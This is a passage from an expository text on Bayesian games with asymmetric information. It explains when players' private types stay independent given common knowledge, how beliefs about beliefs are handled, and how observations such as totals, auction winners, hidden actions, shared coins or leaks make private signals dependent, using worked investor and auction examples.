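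The earlier example, in which moods depend on weather that every player sees, satisfies the condition. In the published paper, Gossner and colleagues then add an ozone level that nobody observes and that affects everyone's chance of being happy, whatever the weather. A player who is happy on a sunny day now thinks the ozone level is probably good but isn't sure, so that player believes the others' moods are dependent. The weather is still common knowledge, but it no longer accounts for the dependence between moods. The weather and the ozone level together would, but the ozone level is not common knowledge. The investors have the same problem with the quality of the project.

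A hidden state does not always cause this problem. In the earlier example with numbered moods, from Gossner and colleagues' working paper, each player's own mood reveals the ozone level. A player with mood 2 therefore regards the others' moods as independent, each equally likely to be 2 or 4.

Applying the theorem requires the most detailed common-knowledge variable, which Robert Aumann showed how to construct. Two possible combinations of types are linked if at least one player has the same type in both, and all combinations connected by a chain of links form one group. The variable is the group that contains the actual combination. In the example with numbered moods, there are two groups because no link leads from a combination of 2s and 4s to a combination of −1s and 1s. With the three investors, changing one signal at a time can turn any combination of signals into any other, so there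 is only one group, and the players have no informative common knowledge about their signals. By the theorem, the signals could be subjectively independent only if they were unconditionally independent, which they are not.

The construction depends only on which combinations are possible, not on their probabilities. Gossner and colleagues prove that if the variable it produces does not make the types independent, no other common-knowledge variable can.

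### Why the theorem holds

Suppose all players' types are independent given a common-knowledge variable C. Player i knows C from its own type, θ_i. Given C, the rest of θ_i is uninformative about the other players' types, so those types are still independent of one another after player i conditions on θ_i.

For the other direction, take three players whose types are subjectively independent. Then

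θ_3 ⊥ θ_2 | θ_1,

θ_3 ⊥ θ_1 | θ_2.

The first line describes player 1's view of the other two, and the second describes player 2's. The first line implies that the probability of θ_3 given both θ_1 and θ_2 depends only on θ_1, and the second implies that it depends only on θ_2. The probability is therefore the same for any two possible pairs (θ_1, θ_2) that share an entry, and so it is constant along any chain of possible pairs in which each shares an entry with the next. It can depend only on which group of pairs linked by such chains contains (θ_1, θ_2), and this group is what players 1 and 2 have as common knowledge.

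*On the Intersection and Composition properties of conditional independence* (Boege, 2025) presents this step as a general fact about three random variables, known in information theory as the double Markov property. If all possible pairs belong to a single group, θ_3 is independent of θ_1 and θ_2 together, which is the conclusion of the intersection rule from the previous section. The rule therefore holds even when some combinations have zero probability, as long as chains of links connect all the possible pairs.

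The proof still has to show that player 3 knows whatever is common knowledge between players 1 and 2. Suppose that players 1 and 2 saw the same coin toss and player 3's type does not reveal the result. Player 3 then thinks that player 1 may have seen heads and that player 2 may have seen tails. Under subjective independence, player 3 regards their types as independent and so must think that both may be true at once, which is impossible. Whatever is common knowledge between players 1 and 2 is therefore common knowledge among all three, and given this common knowledge, θ_3 is independent of the other two types. Repeating the argument for θ_1 and θ_2 shows that all three types are independent given this common knowledge. The same reasoning works with more players if each step includes the extra types.

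The theorem fails for two players because each has only one opponent, which makes subjective independence trivial. Common knowledge may still not explain why the two types are related. It does so only in a special case, which can be seen in a table of joint probabilities with one player's types as rows and the other's as columns. *A short proof of the Gács–Körner theorem* (2023) describes this case: the non-zero entries form separate rectangles that share no rows or columns, and the types are independent within each rectangle. The table for two investors is a single rectangle, but the signals aren't independent within it, because both are high with probability 0.34 instead of 0.25. In the earlier example with numbers from 1 to 3, where the pair (1, 1) never occurs, the eight possible pairs form one linked group that isn't a rectangle.

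The players must also agree on the probabilities. Gossner and colleagues imagine three people who each believe they set the mood for the group. Each thinks his own mood is happy with probability 0.5 and that each of the others shares his mood with probability 0.9, independently. All three know they disagree in this way. Each regards the others' moods as independent given his own, so subjective independence holds. However, nothing informative about the moods is common knowledge, and nobody thinks the three moods are independent. Each gives probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 to all three being happy, whereas independence would give 0.125.

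If all three accepted player 1's probabilities, subjective independence would fail for player 2. When happy, he would assign probability 0.9 to player 1 being happy and 0.82 to player 3 being happy. He would assign 0.81 to both being happy, whereas independence requires the product, 0.738.

### Beliefs about beliefs

To predict what investor 2 will do, investor 3 has to consider how likely investor 2 thinks the project is to be good. Investor 2's choice may also depend on what he thinks investor 3 believes, and so on. Harsanyi's types handle this regress in principle, since a player's type determines their beliefs of every order. But in a long game where players keep receiving private information, a type becomes a long list of observations, and a strategy that depends on the whole list is very hard to compute. Analysts would like to replace the list with a short summary, but doing so can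 bring the regress back.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos study a game with a fixed hidden state in which players make new private observations every round. The natural summary of player i's observations is a private belief ξ_i, where ξ_i(s) is the probability that player i gives to state s. If everyone acts on such beliefs, player i needs a belief about ξ_j to predict player j. That belief is also private, so player j seems to need a belief about it, and player i then seems to need a belief about that belief. The chain would end only if the beliefs at some level were public, or if everyone knew how to compute them from the beliefs at earlier levels.

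Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos show that it ends at the second level. Let π_j(ξ_j | s) be the probability that player j's private belief is ξ_j, for someone who knows the state and the public history. Their Lemma 1 is the product formula for beliefs instead of types:

π(ξ_1, ..., ξ_n | s) = π_1(ξ_1 | s) × ... × π_n(ξ_n | s).

It holds because player i computes ξ_i from the public history and its own observations, and these observations are independent of the other players' given the state and the public history. To find what player i thinks about the others' beliefs, we average over the state using player i's own belief:

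P(ξ_−i | player i's information) = Σ π(ξ_−i | s) × ξ_i(s).

Every player can compute π(ξ_−i | s), so the only private term on the right-hand side is ξ_i. Players still have different beliefs about one another's beliefs, but player i's contain no private information beyond ξ_i.

In the investor example, ξ_i can stand for the probability that investor i gives to a good project. After investor 1 invests, investor 2's ξ_2 is 0.881 or 0.317, depending on his signal. Its average is 0.768 if the project is good and 0.430 if it is bad. Investor 3 therefore expects investor 2's probability to be

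0.768 × ξ_3 + 0.430 × (1 − ξ_3),

which is 0.728 if investor 3 has a high signal and 0.537 if he has a low one. Everybody knows this formula. Investors 2 and 3 are in the same position, so the formula with ξ_2 in place of ξ_3 gives what investor 2 expects of investor 3, and one can apply it repeatedly to climb the chain. An investor with a high signal gives the good state 0.88, expects the other to give it 0.73, and expects the other to expect 0.68 of him. The next number is 0.66. For a low signal the sequence is 0.32, 0.54, 0.61, 0.64. Both sequences approach 0.65, the public probability, so private information matters less and less at higher levels.

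Player i updates its private belief by the following rule:

new ξ_i(s) = ξ_i(s) × (the product of L_j(s) over all players j except i) × P(x_i | s, a) / (the sum of the same expression over all states).

Here a is the combination of actions that everyone has just seen and x_i is player i's next private observation. L_j(s) has the same meaning as before, but it is now an average over the possible beliefs of player j:

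L_j(s) = Σ π_j(ξ_j | s) × σ_j(a_j | ξ_j, h).

The rule leaves out L_i(s) because a player learns nothing from its own action. Investor 3 with a high signal starts with a belief of 0.8 and receives no further signal, so after investor 1's decision his belief is 0.8 × 0.78 / (0.8 × 0.78 + 0.2 × 0.42) = 0.881. He got the same value earlier by starting from the public belief. Everyone can also update π_j without seeing player j's new observation, by allowing for every value it might take.

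Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos then prove that short summaries are enough for equilibrium. If every other player j chooses actions using only ξ_j and the public beliefs π, player i has a best response that also uses only ξ_i and π. If player i deviates from its strategy, the others cannot tell and keep updating π as if it had not. The strategies therefore determine how π changes, and the best strategies depend on those changes, so both have to be found together.

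### Estimates of estimates

The functions π_j are still complicated, because they are probability distributions over beliefs. They become simple in a linear-quadratic-Gaussian game, where the state v has a normal distribution, each observation is v plus normally distributed noise, and rewards are quadratic in v and the actions. If every action is a linear function of the player's estimate of v, all the beliefs are normal, and a mean and a variance fully describe each one. Everyone can calculate the variances, so the estimate is the only private summary a player needs.

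Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Linear Equilibria for Dynamic LQG Games with Asymmetric Information and Dependent Types*, an earlier treatment of this case, describe the chain as one of estimates of estimates. Let v have mean 0 and variance w, and let player j's noise have variance q_j. After one observation x_j, player j's estimate of v is

w / (w + q_j) × x_j.

Player i knows this rule but not x_j. Because it expects the noise in x_j to be zero, its best guess of x_j is its own estimate of v. It therefore expects player j's estimate to be w / (w + q_j) times its own. If all variances are 1 and player i observes 2, its estimate of v is 1, its estimate of player j's estimate is 0.5, and its estimate of player j's estimate of player i's estimate is 0.25.

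The relation remains linear in later rounds. If v̂_i is player i's current estimate, it expects player j's to be

c_j × v̂_i + f_j,

where everyone knows the numbers c_j and f_j. The coefficient c_j depends on the variances and the strategies, so it can be calculated before the game. The term f_j depends on the actions that players have actually taken, so it has to be updated during play.

Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos compute an example with two agents who work on a project with an unknown attribute v, which has variance 1. In each of two rounds they choose efforts a_1 and a_2, and their rewards for the round are

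a_1 v + ½ a_1 a_2 − a_1² for agent 1,

a_2 v + ½ a_1 a_2 − a_2² for agent 2.

Each agent gains when its effort matches the project and when the other agent's effort goes in the same direction, but effort itself lowers its payoff. In equilibrium, each agent's effort is a coefficient times its own estimate, plus a combination of the public terms f_1 and f_2. The coefficients on the agents' own estimates are as follows.

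| Noise variances of agents 1 and 2 | Agent 1, round 1 | Agent 2, round 1 | Agent 1, round 2 | Agent 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.672 | 0.672 | 0.533 | 0.533 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.670 | 0.662 | 0.522 | 0.537 |
| 0 and 2 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.500 | 0.625 |

The round 2 numbers are easy to check because there is no later round to influence. Agent 1's best effort is half its estimate of v plus a quarter of the effort it expects from agent 2. If the coefficients are L_1 and L_2, then L_1 = ½ + ¼ L_2 c_2, and the same equation holds for agent 2 with the subscripts swapped. When both noise variances are 1, each agent can work out the other's first observation from the first effort. It then has three observations, and its estimate gives each a weight of ¼. Only its latest observation is private, so c_1 = c_2 = ¼ and both coefficients are 0.533.

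In a one-round game, c_1 and c_2 would be ½ and the coefficients would be 0.571. The actual first-round value, 0.672, is higher because effort is also a signal. An agent with a positive estimate gains if the other comes to believe that v is large and works harder in the next round, so it has a reason to overdo its effort in the first. The other agent knows the strategy and allows for the extra effort, so neither ends up with a wrong estimate.

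With variances 1 and 2, agent 1, which is better informed, reacts more strongly to its estimate than agent 2 does in round 1, but less strongly in round 2. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos suggest that agent 2 is making up for agent 1's greater effort in the first round. A simpler explanation, based on the round 2 condition, is that agent 1's latest private observation is more precise, so its estimate follows v more closely (c_1 is 0.286 and c_2 is 0.167). Agent 2's estimate of v is then more useful for predicting agent 1 than agent 1's is for predicting agent 2, so agent 2 gives its own estimate more weight.

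In the last row, agent 1 observes v exactly, and agent 2 learns v from agent 1's first effort. Both agents then choose two thirds of v in round 2, as they would if both had observed it from the start. Their round 2 coefficients, 0.500 and 0.625, differ because they exclude the public terms.

Over ten rounds with both variances equal to 1, the coefficients fall towards 0.5. The public history contains more and more of what the agents know, and c_1 and c_2 approach zero. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos also compare the game with a single decision-maker who chooses both efforts and collects both rewards. That decision-maker's total reward per round approaches 1 as the game gets longer, while the two agents earn less. Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos attribute the difference to the agents' growing uncertainty about future rewards, but part of it would remain even if both agents knew v exactly. Their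 total would then average only 8/9 per round, because neither takes into account that its effort also benefits the other.

The chain ends neatly because the state is fixed and everyone sees the actions. *Forward-Backward Dynamic Programming for LQG Dynamic Games with Partial and Asymmetric Information* (Guan, Shames and Summers, 2026) studies a two-player Gaussian game where the players' actions move the state, and each player sees only its own actions and noisy measurements of the state. The players then have no shared record from which to calculate numbers such as c_j and f_j. Guan and colleagues end the chain by assuming that each player uses its own estimate of the state as its estimate of the other's estimate, which amounts to setting c_j to 1 and f_j to 0. In the first round of the two-agent example with noise variances of 1, the correct value of c_j is ½, so the assumption can be far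 off when observations are noisy. They call it their most restrictive assumption and defend it partly with numerical results from related games, in which low-order beliefs approximate higher-order ones with bounded error.

### When the private variables are independent outright

None of this is necessary if the private variables are independent without any condition. A player's private belief about the others is then simply the public one:

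P(θ_−i | θ_i, h) = the product of b_j(θ_j | h) over all players j except i.

Vasal and colleagues rely on this property in their algorithm for computing equilibria, in which all players share one belief about each player's type. *Existence of structured perfect Bayesian equilibrium in dynamic games of asymmetric information* (2020) also uses it to derive every player's beliefs from one common belief. In *Signaling equilibria for dynamic LQG games with asymmetric information*, Vasal and Anastasopoulos (2016) analyse two players whose types follow independent Gaussian processes and find equilibria in which actions are linear in the types. Each player estimates the other's type from public actions alone, so the other player knows that estimate.

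Suppose the three investors were considering three unrelated projects, each equally likely to be good or bad. After investor 1 invested, the other two would believe that her signal was high with probability 0.75, whatever their own signals were, and she would know that they believed this. When all three consider the same project, investor 3 believes her signal is high with probability 0.864 or 0.585, depending on his own signal, and investor 1 cannot tell which.

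## Which observations and strategies make the private variables dependent?

Suppose everyone knows that the project is good and that investors put in money exactly when their signals are high. A newspaper then reports that exactly one of investors 1 and 2 has invested, without saying which. Exactly one of their signals must be high, so anyone who learns investor 1's signal now also knows investor 2's. Before the report, the signals were independent given the state. The report makes them dependent without changing anyone's belief about the state.

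Knowing the state removes the dependence that comes from averaging over states. If the private variables also stay the same over time, any remaining dependence comes from violating condition 2 (players act only on their own private variable, the public history and independent randomness), condition 3 (everyone sees every action and nothing else that depends on the private variables) or condition 4 (everyone knows the strategies). The newspaper report violates condition 3. In all the following examples, everyone knows the state.

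### The sign rule

Let two players' private variables each be 1 or 0, independent given the state, with probabilities p_1 and p_2 of being 1. As before, ℓ(θ_1, θ_2) is the probability of the public observation for each pair of values, and L is its overall probability. After the observation, the pair (1, 1) has probability p_1p_2ℓ(1, 1)/L, and the other three pairs have similar formulas. The covariance of the two variables is the probability that both are 1 minus the product of their separate probabilities of being 1. For binary variables this equals P(1, 1)P(0, 0) − P(1, 0)P(0, 1), so

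covariance = p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2) × [ℓ(1, 1)ℓ(0, 0) − ℓ(1, 0)ℓ(0, 1)] / L².

Only the square bracket can be zero or negative. If it is positive, learning that one variable is 1 makes the other more likely to be 1, and if it is negative, less likely. The prior probabilities affect the strength of the dependence but not its sign. For the newspaper report, the bracket is 0 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1.

The negative case is called explaining away. Henrion and Druzdzel (2013), in *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, describe a man who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold or be allergic to a cat. In their example, a cold and an allergic reaction are independent, and each has probability 0.08. Either one alone causes sneezing with probability 0.9, both together cause it with probability 0.99, and nothing else causes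 it. Sneezing makes the two causes negatively dependent because 0.99 × 0 is less than 0.9 × 0.9. It also raises the probability of a cold from 0.08 to 0.52. If the man then learns he is having an allergic reaction, that probability drops to 0.09, because the allergy already accounts for the sneezing. Henrion and Druzdzel prove that comparing these products gives the correct sign of the dependence for any two independent yes-or-no causes of a common effect.

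Their example of the opposite case is a fire that needs both flammable material and a source of ignition. Say smoke appears with probability 0.9 when both are present and 0.1 otherwise. The product of the probabilities of smoke with both and with neither, 0.9 × 0.1, then exceeds the product with only flammable material and with only a source of ignition, 0.1 × 0.1. So once smoke has been seen, finding flammable material makes a source of ignition more likely.

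Wellman and Henrion (1993), in *Explaining 'explaining away'*, use the term product synergy for the property that decides between the two patterns. Druzdzel and Henrion (2013), in *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes*, point out that it must be checked separately for each outcome. If the man does not sneeze, the four probabilities are 0.01, 0.1, 0.1 and 1. The products 0.01 × 1 and 0.1 × 0.1 are equal, so he can keep thinking about colds and cats separately.

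Two variables can reinforce each other's effect on an outcome without having positive product synergy. Suppose the outcome has probability 0.9 when both variables are 1, 0.5 when only one is, and 0.2 when neither is. Each variable alone adds 0.3 to the probability, and together they add 0.7, which is more than the sum of their separate effects. But 0.9 × 0.2 is less than 0.5 × 0.5, so observing the outcome makes the variables negatively dependent.

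In a graph, sneezing is a collider, a variable with arrows coming in from two others. Observing a collider, or something that depends on it, can make those two variables dependent. The graph shows only that this may happen, and observing no sneezing leaves them independent. For two players whose variables have more than two values, the likelihood has product form exactly when the two products are equal for every choice of two values per player.

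### Totals, prices and winners

The public often learns a joint outcome without seeing the individual actions, and this can make the private signals dependent. Suppose two investors' signals are independent and each is high with probability 1/2, and each investor again invests only if their signal is high. If the public learns only that at least one of them invested, three equally likely pairs of signals remain. Each signal is now high with probability 2/3, so both would be high with probability 4/9 if the signals were still independent, but the actual probability is 1/3. Learning that both invested leaves the signals independent, because it is a separate fact about each investor.

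When strategies are randomised, observing only a total still makes the signals dependent, but less strongly. Suppose two investors invest with the original probabilities of 0.9 after a high signal and 0.3 after a low one. Exactly one of them invests with probability 0.18 if both signals are high, 0.66 if one is, and 0.42 if neither is. In the good state, each signal is high with probability 0.8 before the total is observed and 0.643 after observing that exactly one investor invested. If the signals were still independent, both would be high with probability 0.414, the square of 0.643, but the actual probability is 0.336. A total of zero or two would reveal each investor's action and leave the signals independent.

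A price can reveal how many sellers have low costs. Suppose there are two sellers, and each brings two units to market if its costs are low and one if they are high. A price that reveals a total supply of three units then also reveals that exactly one seller has low costs.

Announcing the winner of an auction usually makes the bidders' values positively dependent. Suppose two bidders each independently value an object highly or not, with equal probability. The higher value wins, and a coin settles ties. Bidder 1 wins with probability 1/2 if the values are equal, 1 if only hers is high, and 0 if only bidder 2's is high. Once the public hears that she won, her value is high with probability 3/4 and his with probability 1/4. Both are high with probability 1/4, which is more than 3/16, the product of those two probabilities.

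Further announcements can restore independence. Suppose values are continuous and all bidders use the same rule, which assigns higher bids to higher values. If the auctioneer announces the winner and the winning bid, the public can work out the winner's value. It learns only that each loser's value is lower, which is a separate condition on each loser. With three bidders, announcing the second-highest bid without naming the bidder makes the losers' values dependent, because one loser has exactly the value that this bid reveals and the other has a lower one.

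Doubt about a report can also create dependence. If a report that neither of two signals is high is known to be correct, both signals are certainly low, so no dependence arises. But suppthe source is wrong one time in ten, so that the report has probability 0.9 when both signals are low and 0.1 otherwise. If the signals were initially independent and each was low with probability 1/2, then after the report each is low with probability 0.833. Both are low with probability 0.75, rather than the 0.694 that independence would imply. If one signal then turns out to be high, the report was wrong, and the probability that the other is high returns to 1/2.

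Two players' private variables can also become dependent when no single observation connects them. If exactly one of investors 1 and 2 invested, and exactly one of investors 2 and 3 invested, then investors 1 and 3 must have the same signal. The two negative dependences combine into a positive one. Henrion and Druzdzel multiply signs in the same way to trace evidence through longer chains of causes.

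The sign rule also gives the sign of the correlation that survival alone creates between the two types in Lukyanov's model of audits. With the earlier numbers, a violating firm survives a period with probability 0.9 if the inspector has limited capacity and 0.7 otherwise, and a compliant firm always survives. Since 0.9 × 1 exceeds 0.7 × 1, violation and limited capacity are positively correlated among survivors.

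If each type keeps behaving in the same way, the dependence grows over time. After five periods, 78% of the surviving violators face an inspector with limited capacity, up from 50% at the start. But pairs of a violator and a limited-capacity inspector fall from 25% to 21% of all surviving pairs, because compliant firms are never caught and make up a growing share. Lukyanov shows that both trends can occur together in equilibrium, so a stronger association between two types does not mean that the pair has become more common.

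### Payoffs that players see during the game

Observing payoffs can break condition 3 even when every action is public, so Vasal and colleagues keep payoffs hidden until the game ends. In one of their applications, users of a wireless network each know the quality of their own channel, but interference makes a user's data rate depend on the other users' channels and actions as well. A user who observed its own rate would learn about a combination of the others' private variables. Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis (2015), in *Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information*, also let payoffs depend on everyone's private variables and assume that players don't observe the payoffs.

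In one example, two partners work on a joint project in full view. Each is able with probability 1/2, independently of the other. The project succeeds with probability 0.9 if both are able, 0.3 if one is, and 0.1 if neither is. Each able partner triples the chance of success, so the likelihood of success is a product of one factor per partner, and their abilities remain independent after a success. A failure makes their abilities dependent, because its probabilities of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9 do not factor in this way (0.1 × 0.9 is far below 0.7 × 0.7). After a failure, each partner is able with probability 1/3. If partner 1 then proves to be able, the probability that partner 2 is able falls to 0.125, because partner 2 now looks responsible for the failure. If partner 1 proves not to be able, it rises to 0.4375.

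Letting only partner 1 see the result does not remove the dependence. She then has private evidence about partner 2's ability, and her later actions can reveal some of it to everyone else.

### Hidden actions

When nobody sees the actions, the public may have to rely on one signal that depends on all of them. Suppose two workers each have low or high costs, with equal probability, and work only if their costs are low. Output is high with probability 0.9 if both work, 0.5 if one does, and 0.1 if neither does. Neither high nor low output has product form, and each makes the workers' costs negatively dependent, since 0.9 × 0.1 is less than 0.5 × 0.5.

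Each worker also knows whether he worked. After low output, worker 1 believes that worker 2 has low costs with probability 0.167 if worker 1 worked, and 0.357 if he did not. The costs were independent at the start, so both types of worker 1 held the same belief about worker 2 before the signal. After the signal, their beliefs differ, and worker 2 does not know which belief worker 1 holds.

*An Approach to Stochastic Dynamic Games with Asymmetric Information and Hidden Actions* (Ouyang, Tavafoghi and Teneketzis, 2023) analyses a general class of such games. In each round, all players receive a common noisy observation of the system and of everyone's previous actions, and each player also receives a private one. The method uses joint beliefs about both the system and summaries of everyone's private information, rather than a separate belief about each player.

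There is one such joint belief for each player's point of view, and everyone can calculate all of them. These beliefs must remain usable even if a player secretly departs from its strategy. To construct the belief for player i, Ouyang and colleagues therefore assume that player i chose every action with equal probability while the others followed their strategies. This gives the right answer because player i knows its own actions, and once it takes them into account, its beliefs about the others don't depend on the rule it used to choose them.

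Separate noisy signals do not make the private variables dependent. In the 2015 model of Ouyang and colleagues, everyone sees the actions and one noisy reading of each player's private variable, with independent errors. The likelihood of the readings is therefore a product with one factor per player. This holds even if a reading depends on other players' actions, because those actions are public. For example, suppose two private variables can each be high or low, each reading is right with probability 0.8, and both readings are high. The likelihood is 0.64 if both variables are high, 0.16 if only the first is high, 0.16 if only the second is high, and 0.04 if both are low. Since 0.64 × 0.04 equals 0.16 × 0.16, the readings introduce no dependence.

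However, the errors must be independent. If one faulty instrument produced both readings, so that they were always both right or both wrong, two high readings would mean that the private variables were either both high or both low.

### A coin that only the players see

Players can create the same problem themselves by sharing a source of randomness, which breaks condition 2. Let θ_1 and θ_2 each be 0 or 1 with equal probability. Before acting, both players see a fair coin flip that nobody else sees. Each player plays its own θ_i if the coin lands tails and the opposite if it lands heads, so a_i = θ_i XOR c, where c is 0 for tails and 1 for heads.

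An outsider learns nothing from a single action, because each action has probability 1/2 whatever the player's private variable is. But if both players choose 1, then either both variables are 1 and the coin landed tails, or both are 0 and it landed heads. The outsider learns that the variables are equal, but nothing about either one separately. An outsider who kept a separate belief about each player's variable would leave both beliefs at 1/2 and miss that the variables are equal.

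The private variables become dependent because the coin is hidden. If everyone saw it, it would be part of the public history, and each action would reveal that player's variable. The players do see the coin, so they learn each other's variables exactly.

A general formula shows when a hidden switch of this kind matters. Let the switch be in position A with probability r and in position B otherwise, and let the players choose independently once its position is given. Write f_A(θ_1) and f_B(θ_1) for the probability of player 1's observed action in each position, and g_A(θ_2) and g_B(θ_2) for player 2's. The likelihood is

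ℓ(θ_1, θ_2) = r f_A(θ_1) g_A(θ_2) + (1 − r) f_B(θ_1) g_B(θ_2),

and multiplying out gives

ℓ(1, 1)ℓ(0, 0) − ℓ(1, 0)ℓ(0, 1) = r(1 − r) × [f_A(1)f_B(0) − f_A(0)f_B(1)] × [g_A(1)g_B(0) − g_A(0)g_B(1)].

A bracket is zero if that player's action is equally strong evidence about its private variable in both positions of the switch. The switch therefore makes the private variables dependent only if it changes what an observer should infer from each player's action. The dependence is positive if both inferences shift in the same direction and negative if they shift in opposite directions. For the coin, both brackets are 1 and the result is 1/4.

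### Leaked information

Condition 2 also fails if a player has privately learned another player's variable and acts on it. Suppose everyone knows that investor 2 has seen investor 1's signal and invests exactly when both signals are high. If he stays out, at least one signal is low, so the signals become negatively dependent. One could count what he saw as part of his own private variable, but then the private variables would not be independent initially, because his would include investor 1's signal.

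Leaking an action can create less dependence than leaking a private variable. If everyone knows that investor 2 saw investor 1's action before choosing, and both actions then become public, the likelihood is the product σ_1(a_1 | θ_1, h) × σ_2(a_2 | θ_2, h, a_1), just as when players move in turn. It remains a product if the public is unsure whether investor 2 saw the action, because only investor 2's factor changes.

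Uncertainty about who saw whom can make the signals dependent. Suppose one of the two investors, chosen with equal probability, sees the other's choice and copies it, while the other follows their own signal. Both invest. If investor 2 copied, investor 1's signal is high and investor 2's could be either high or low. If investor 1 copied, investor 2's signal is high and investor 1's could be either. The probability that both invest is 1 when both signals are high, 1/2 when one is, and 0 when neither is, so seeing both invest makes the signals negatively dependent. If the signals were initially independent and each high with probability 1/2, each is now high with probability 3/4, but both are high with probability 1/2 rather than the 9/16 that independence would imply.

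Häfner, Pycia and Zeng (2026), in *Mechanism Design with Information Leakage*, study games in which a hidden ranking of the players determines who sees whose simultaneous actions. Each player knows whose actions it sees but may not know the rest of the ranking, and the game's designer cannot make the rules depend on the ranking. Their motivating examples include eavesdropping in online auctions and blockchain traders who see slower traders' orders before those orders take effect.

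Leaks can change who wins a first-price auction, where the highest bidder pays its own bid. Bidders normally bid less than the object is worth to them, so a bidder who sees a rival's bid can win by going slightly higher, even if the rival values the object more. Häfner and colleagues call an equilibrium leakage-proof if players have no reason to use leaked actions, whatever the ranking. A second-price auction has such an equilibrium because bidding one's true value is still optimal after seeing the other bids. A suitably designed Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it, also has one because only one bidder acts at a time. Without leaks, the first-price and Dutch auctions are strategically equivalent.

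Their main theorem concerns a designer who wants each type of player to receive the same expected payoff under every possible pattern of leaks. A game can achieve this only if it has a leakage-proof equilibrium with those payoffs once we remove the histories that never occur in equilibrium. The proof uses leaks that are very rare but show one player everything when they happen. That player's expected payoff must be the same as without the leak, so the player cannot gain by using what they saw.

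A leakage-proof equilibrium also keeps beliefs separate. If players ignore the information that leaks to them, condition 2 holds again, and the likelihood is a product even for an observer who does not know who saw whom.

### An unknown convention

Wrong assumptions about the strategies leave the beliefs about the players separate. But uncertainty about a convention that all the players share breaks condition 4 and may make those beliefs dependent.

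Suppose investors are either all bold or all cautious, with equal probability. Bold investors put in money with probability 0.9 after a high signal and 0.7 after a low one. For cautious investors, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. If two investors both invest, the likelihood is

(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 2 = 0.53

when both signals are high, 0.34 when one is, and 0.25 when neither is. Since 0.53 × 0.25 = 0.1325 and 0.34 × 0.34 = 0.1156, the signals are positively dependent. If investor 1 turns out to have invested after a low signal, the bold convention becomes more likely, and investor 2's decision is then weaker evidence of a high signal.

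If each investor were bold or cautious independently of the other, the observer could average each strategy separately. A high signal would lead to investment with probability 0.7 and a low one with probability 0.4, and the likelihood would be a product again. The observer's uncertainty about the strategies therefore creates dependence only if it concerns something the investors share, however large it is. A lasting convention is also easier to handle than one chosen by a new coin toss each round. If many other investors follow the same convention, their decisions soon reveal it, and the factor r(1 − r) in the formula for a hidden switch approaches zero.

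Averaging over a hidden variable can reverse a sign. In an example from Druzdzel and Henrion, an outcome depends on two variables and on a third that nobody observes. When the third is present, the outcome has probability 0.99 if both of the others are present, 0.8 if one is, and 0.6 if neither is. When the third is absent, the probabilities are 0.99, 0.2 and 0. The sign is negative in both cases. But if the third variable is present with probability 1/2, the averages are 0.99, 0.5 and 0.3, and the sign becomes positive because 0.99 × 0.3 exceeds 0.5 × 0.5. The sign is positive whenever the probability that the third variable is present lies between about 0.13 and 0.85. An observer who cannot see the third variable therefore has to average the likelihoods before applying the sign rule.

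The table lists the likelihoods for the main examples. A 1 means a high signal or value, an able partner, or a worker with low costs. The first number in each pair belongs to player 1.

| What the public learns | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both invested | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| At least one invested | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
| Exactly one invested | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | negative |
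| Bidder 1 won | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| The joint project succeeded | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | none |
| The joint project failed | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | negative |
| Output was high, efforts hidden | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 | negative |
| Two separate readings were both high | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.04 | none |
| Both played 1, using a hidden coin | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | positive |
| Both invested, and investor 2 copied | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none |
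| Both invested, and one of them copied | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | negative |
| Both invested, shared convention unknown | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 | positive |

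## What happens when the state or the private variables change over time?

The theorem assumes that the state and the private variables stay the same throughout the game. But they can change, as when a firm's costs rise or fall, investors receive news, or a good project turns bad. In each round, the players then act first, and the variables change afterwards. Updating on the actions keeps an observer's beliefs in product form, as before, so the beliefs can lose that form only when the variables change. Whether they do depends on what determines each variable's next value.

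### A fixed state and new private signals

Suppose the project's quality never changes, but each investor receives a new private signal every round. An investor's private variable is now the list of all signals received so far. If the new signals are independent given the state and the previous actions, as in the game of Heydaribeni and Anastasopoulos, the arrival of a signal x_i only adds a factor to the belief about player i:

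new b_i(old list, x_i | s) = b_i(old list | s) × Q_i(x_i | s, a).

Here Q_i(x_i | s, a) is the probability of the new signal. Each factor still involves only one player, so the longer lists are independent given the state.

Public actions can affect how informative the signals are. Suppose investor 1 can inspect the project's accounts because she has invested. Her second signal is then right with probability 0.9, while investor 2's is right with probability 0.8. In the good state, both of her signals are high with probability 0.923 × 0.9 = 0.831, and both of his are high with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. All four are high with probability 0.831 × 0.64 = 0.532. The public probability of a good project stays at 0.65, because the public has not seen the new signals.

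A new signal may also depend on the same player's earlier ones, for example if an analyst tends to repeat her own mistakes. It must not depend on another player's earlier signals.

### Private variables that each follow their own rule

The main model of Vasal and colleagues has no common state. The private variables start out independent, and each then moves by its own rule Q_i(θ_i' | θ_i, a), the probability that player i's next value is θ_i' given its current value and everyone's latest actions. Chance moves the variables independently of one another. The belief about player i changes as follows:

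new b_i(θ_i') = Σ b_i(θ_i | h) × σ_i(a_i | θ_i, h) × Q_i(θ_i' | θ_i, a) / L_i.

The sum runs over the current values θ_i, and L_i is again the probability of the action. This formula, the belief filter, weights the old belief in each θ_i by the action's probability given that value, divides by L_i as before, and then applies Q_i. If L_i is zero, Vasal and colleagues apply Q_i to the old belief.

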